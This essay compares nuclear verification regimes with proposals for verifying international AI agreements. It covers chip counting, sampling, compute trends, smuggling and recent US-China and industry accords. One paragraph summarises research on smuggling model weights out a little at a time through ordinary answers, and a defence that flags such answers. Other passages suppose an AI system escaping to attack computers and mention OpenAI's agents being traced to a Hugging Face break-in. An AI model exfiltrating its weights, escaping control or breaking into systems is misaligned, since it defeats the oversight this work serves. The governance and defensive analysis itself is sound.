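The agency tries to detect missing nuclear material before there is enough of it to make a bomb. It sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, though critics think a skilled designer would need much less. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. In 2022 the agency's budget for verification was about $150 million.

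Inspectors can detect missing material without testing every container. Suppose a plant has 10,000 containers and the operator has removed a little material from 1% of them. If inspectors test 230 at random, the chance that all of those are intact is about 0.99²³⁰, or 10%, so they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one with material missing. For the most sensitive materials, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection.

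According to Baker, no country has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under the treaty's full inspections. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did so while inspectors were visiting their declared sites. Iraq worked in buildings next to the ones the inspectors checked. The world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

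Negotiators had knowingly left this gap. They expected intelligence services to find secret plants, thought most countries could not build them, and doubted that governments would let inspectors go anywhere they liked. After the discovery in Iraq, the agency wrote the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors into almost any location to look for traces of nuclear material. Each country has to accept it separately, and many have not. The agency still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

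Inspectors can report a problem, but other governments have to decide how to respond. The Additional Protocol helped inspectors find uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, but it gave them no way to make Iran explain the particles. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021 and suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That November, the agency reported that for months it had been unable to verify a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

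### An agency for AI

Sam Altman and several critics of his industry have supported creating an agency for AI similar to the IAEA. CIRSD, an international affairs think tank, lists the prominent critics Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus among the supporters. Part of the appeal is that the nuclear treaty offers countries something in return for restraint. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz reviews, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to non-members.

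Vermeer (2024) suggests in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that a nuclear-style system could suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model meets the resource and asset conditions for now, but running an already published model often meets neither. People still disagree about how serious the risk of harm is.

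CIRSD also names several nuclear specialists who have warned against copying the agency too closely. One difficulty is that inspectors need a threshold. The agency can look for 8 missing kilograms of plutonium because a bomb needs roughly that amount, but nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. AI's strategic value also grows gradually, as Kahn and Horowitz point out in AI Frontiers, so any limit on computing would be partly arbitrary. Speed limits are arbitrary too, but a rival could more easily argue that a computing limit was set to suit somebody else.

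Critics also often say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses and that AI has none. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, disputes the claim about nuclear technology. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she points out that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and in 1974 India described its first nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. Governments drew the line through years of technical and political argument. They also adopted the checks that enough countries would accept, which were not always the ones most likely to detect cheating.

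This weakens one objection to an AI agency, because governments could negotiate a line for AI too, though it might not be a good one. Nuclear negotiators could at least tie their rules to a few materials and machines, while an AI model that helps chemists design medicines may need no change to help someone design a poison.

A more basic mismatch is that the agency's compulsory inspections fall on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. The nuclear powers volunteered to open their commercial plants, but not their weapons work, to satisfy countries that feared losing business to uninspected rivals. The most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted the leading countries would miss most of the danger. Agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other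 are a closer precedent.

### From counting missiles to counting chips

The first superpower agreements on missiles, in 1972, had no inspectors, because the Soviet Union feared spying. Each side relied on its own satellites and other equipment. The INF Treaty of 1987 added inspectors. Each country told the other where its missiles were and how many it had, and inspectors then counted and measured them, sometimes with a tape measure. Each country also had thirty monitors living beside a missile factory in the other to check what left it.

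Later treaties applied similar methods to long-range missiles. Under New START, soldiers put a soft cover over the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Detailed declarations also made lies easier to detect. If Russia reported only a national total, an inspector would have to find most of its missiles to prove the figure false. If it listed the number at each base, a visit to one base might be enough.

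Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest system for each of the three kinds of agreement he studied: non-proliferation, limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because few countries seem to have tried to cheat under those systems and some violations could have gone undetected.

Baker thinks inspectors could monitor AI through specialised chips, roughly as they monitor nuclear programmes through uranium and plutonium. Yonadav Shavit, whose work he builds on, proposed that each chip should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run to check the record. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for containers of uranium. If someone had misused 1% of the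 chips, inspectors would need to check about 230 chips, whether the data centre had ten thousand or a million.

| Nuclear practice | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments declare uranium and plutonium | Governments declare advanced chips | Companies have already sold millions of chips with no common register |
| Missiles carry serial numbers | Each chip has a built-in identity | A forger might copy it |
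| Seals and cameras protect stored material | Chips keep a secure log of their use | A government could attack its own chips in private |
| Inspectors measure a random sample | Inspectors check a random sample of logs | Companies fear losing trade secrets |
| Satellites look for secret plants | Satellites and electricity records reveal data centres | Small sites look ordinary |
| Swabs pick up uranium particles | None | Computing leaves no residue |

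Baker argues that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that governments solved for nuclear weapons, if engineers first develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips and governments set up a limited system they can expand later. He acknowledges that these are large conditions. He is most persuasive on secrecy, because two enemies who let each other's inspectors stand beside their warheads could probably find a way to let them near their computers.

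### Where chip counting fails

Chip accounting can't undo the copying of a finished model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up roughly a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive. One server with a few advanced chips may be enough to run it. Verification therefore has to work before a dangerous model is finished, or its developer has to guard it extremely well afterwards.

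The computing needed to train a given model also keeps falling, and much faster than the amount of plutonium in a bomb has fallen. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 12,500 in two years and 1,600 in four. The paper's margin of error for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which would put the four-year figure between about 130 and 9,300 chips.

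A secret site would also be harder to spot if it needed fewer chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server. A hundred thousand of them would draw about 140 megawatts, and a site that size would be hard to hide from satellites. Sixteen hundred would draw a little over 2 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory.

AI chips are small, emit no telltale radiation and are worth smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Inspectors cannot account for every chip when estimates of how many are missing differ by a factor of ten or more.

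Chip counting still has some use despite these problems. The most capable new models will probably still need enormous data centres, even if last year's models come to need fewer chips. Governments could therefore use chip counts to slow the development of the most capable models, or at least to know who was building them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to stop the bomb from spreading, but governments would struggle to do the same for long with a known AI capability.

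### Newer technical work

In a later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. They also say that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these tools.

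Rinberg and colleagues address the copying problem in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They consider an attacker who controls a company's server and smuggles out a model a little at a time, hidden in its ordinary answers. Their defence recomputes a sample of answers and flags any that the model would have been very unlikely to give. In their tests it slowed the theft more than 200-fold, though it would not stop an employee from copying the model onto a drive and taking it.

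As AI needs less compute, proposed limits extend to very small installations. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which a small company could afford. Inspectors would therefore have to watch universities and ordinary businesses as well as the giant data centres that Baker had in mind.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software, which customers can choose to install, that can estimate a chip's location from the time signals take to reach the company's servers. A few months earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable them. A monitoring feature designed by one country's company will look like a spying device to a rival country, so both sides would need to be able to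 examine it. American and Soviet inspectors faced a milder version of this problem and solved it partly by letting the host country check their equipment.

### What governments and companies have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

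Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called the accord a promise to "self-police" in its headline. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

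| Arrangement | Closest nuclear precedent | Who can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on accidents | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue | The talks before the 1972 missile agreements | Nobody |
| White House accord | Self-policing by American nuclear plant operators from 1979 | An outside auditor, without legal powers |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Resident monitors at missile factories | Outside experts, by invitation |
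| The European Union's AI Act | National regulation of nuclear power | The European Commission, for general-purpose models sold in the EU |

The incident channel is most like the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither country had to trust the other's good intentions, because both wanted to avoid a war that started by mistake. The same reasoning could apply if an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. But a government can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and an AI incident may be easier to miss than a nuclear accident. OpenAI, for example, was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

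The history of nuclear power suggests that self-policing works when companies share the risk from an accident and a regulator can punish those that don't cooperate. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it is widely credited with making the plants safer. The operators knew that one more accident could shut them all down, and a federal regulator could punish those that ignored the institute's advice. AI companies may come to fear a shared shutdown too. The accord doesn't give them a regulator, although Trump appointed Jay Clayton in October to lead what he called a Super Intelligence Force.

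The European law is the only arrangement in the table with a legal right of inspection. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. It has no such right over a model that a company keeps for its own use outside Europe, or over a Chinese or American military project.

None of these measures lets one government check what is happening in another's data centres. Baker would not dismiss them for this, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers relied on satellites before they accepted inspectors. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but their inspectors first counted each other's missiles 25 years later, in 1988. In the meantime the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled before it began to fall. If the computing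 needed to train a dangerous model keeps halving every eight months, governments that hope to count chips will have much less than 25 years to agree on how.
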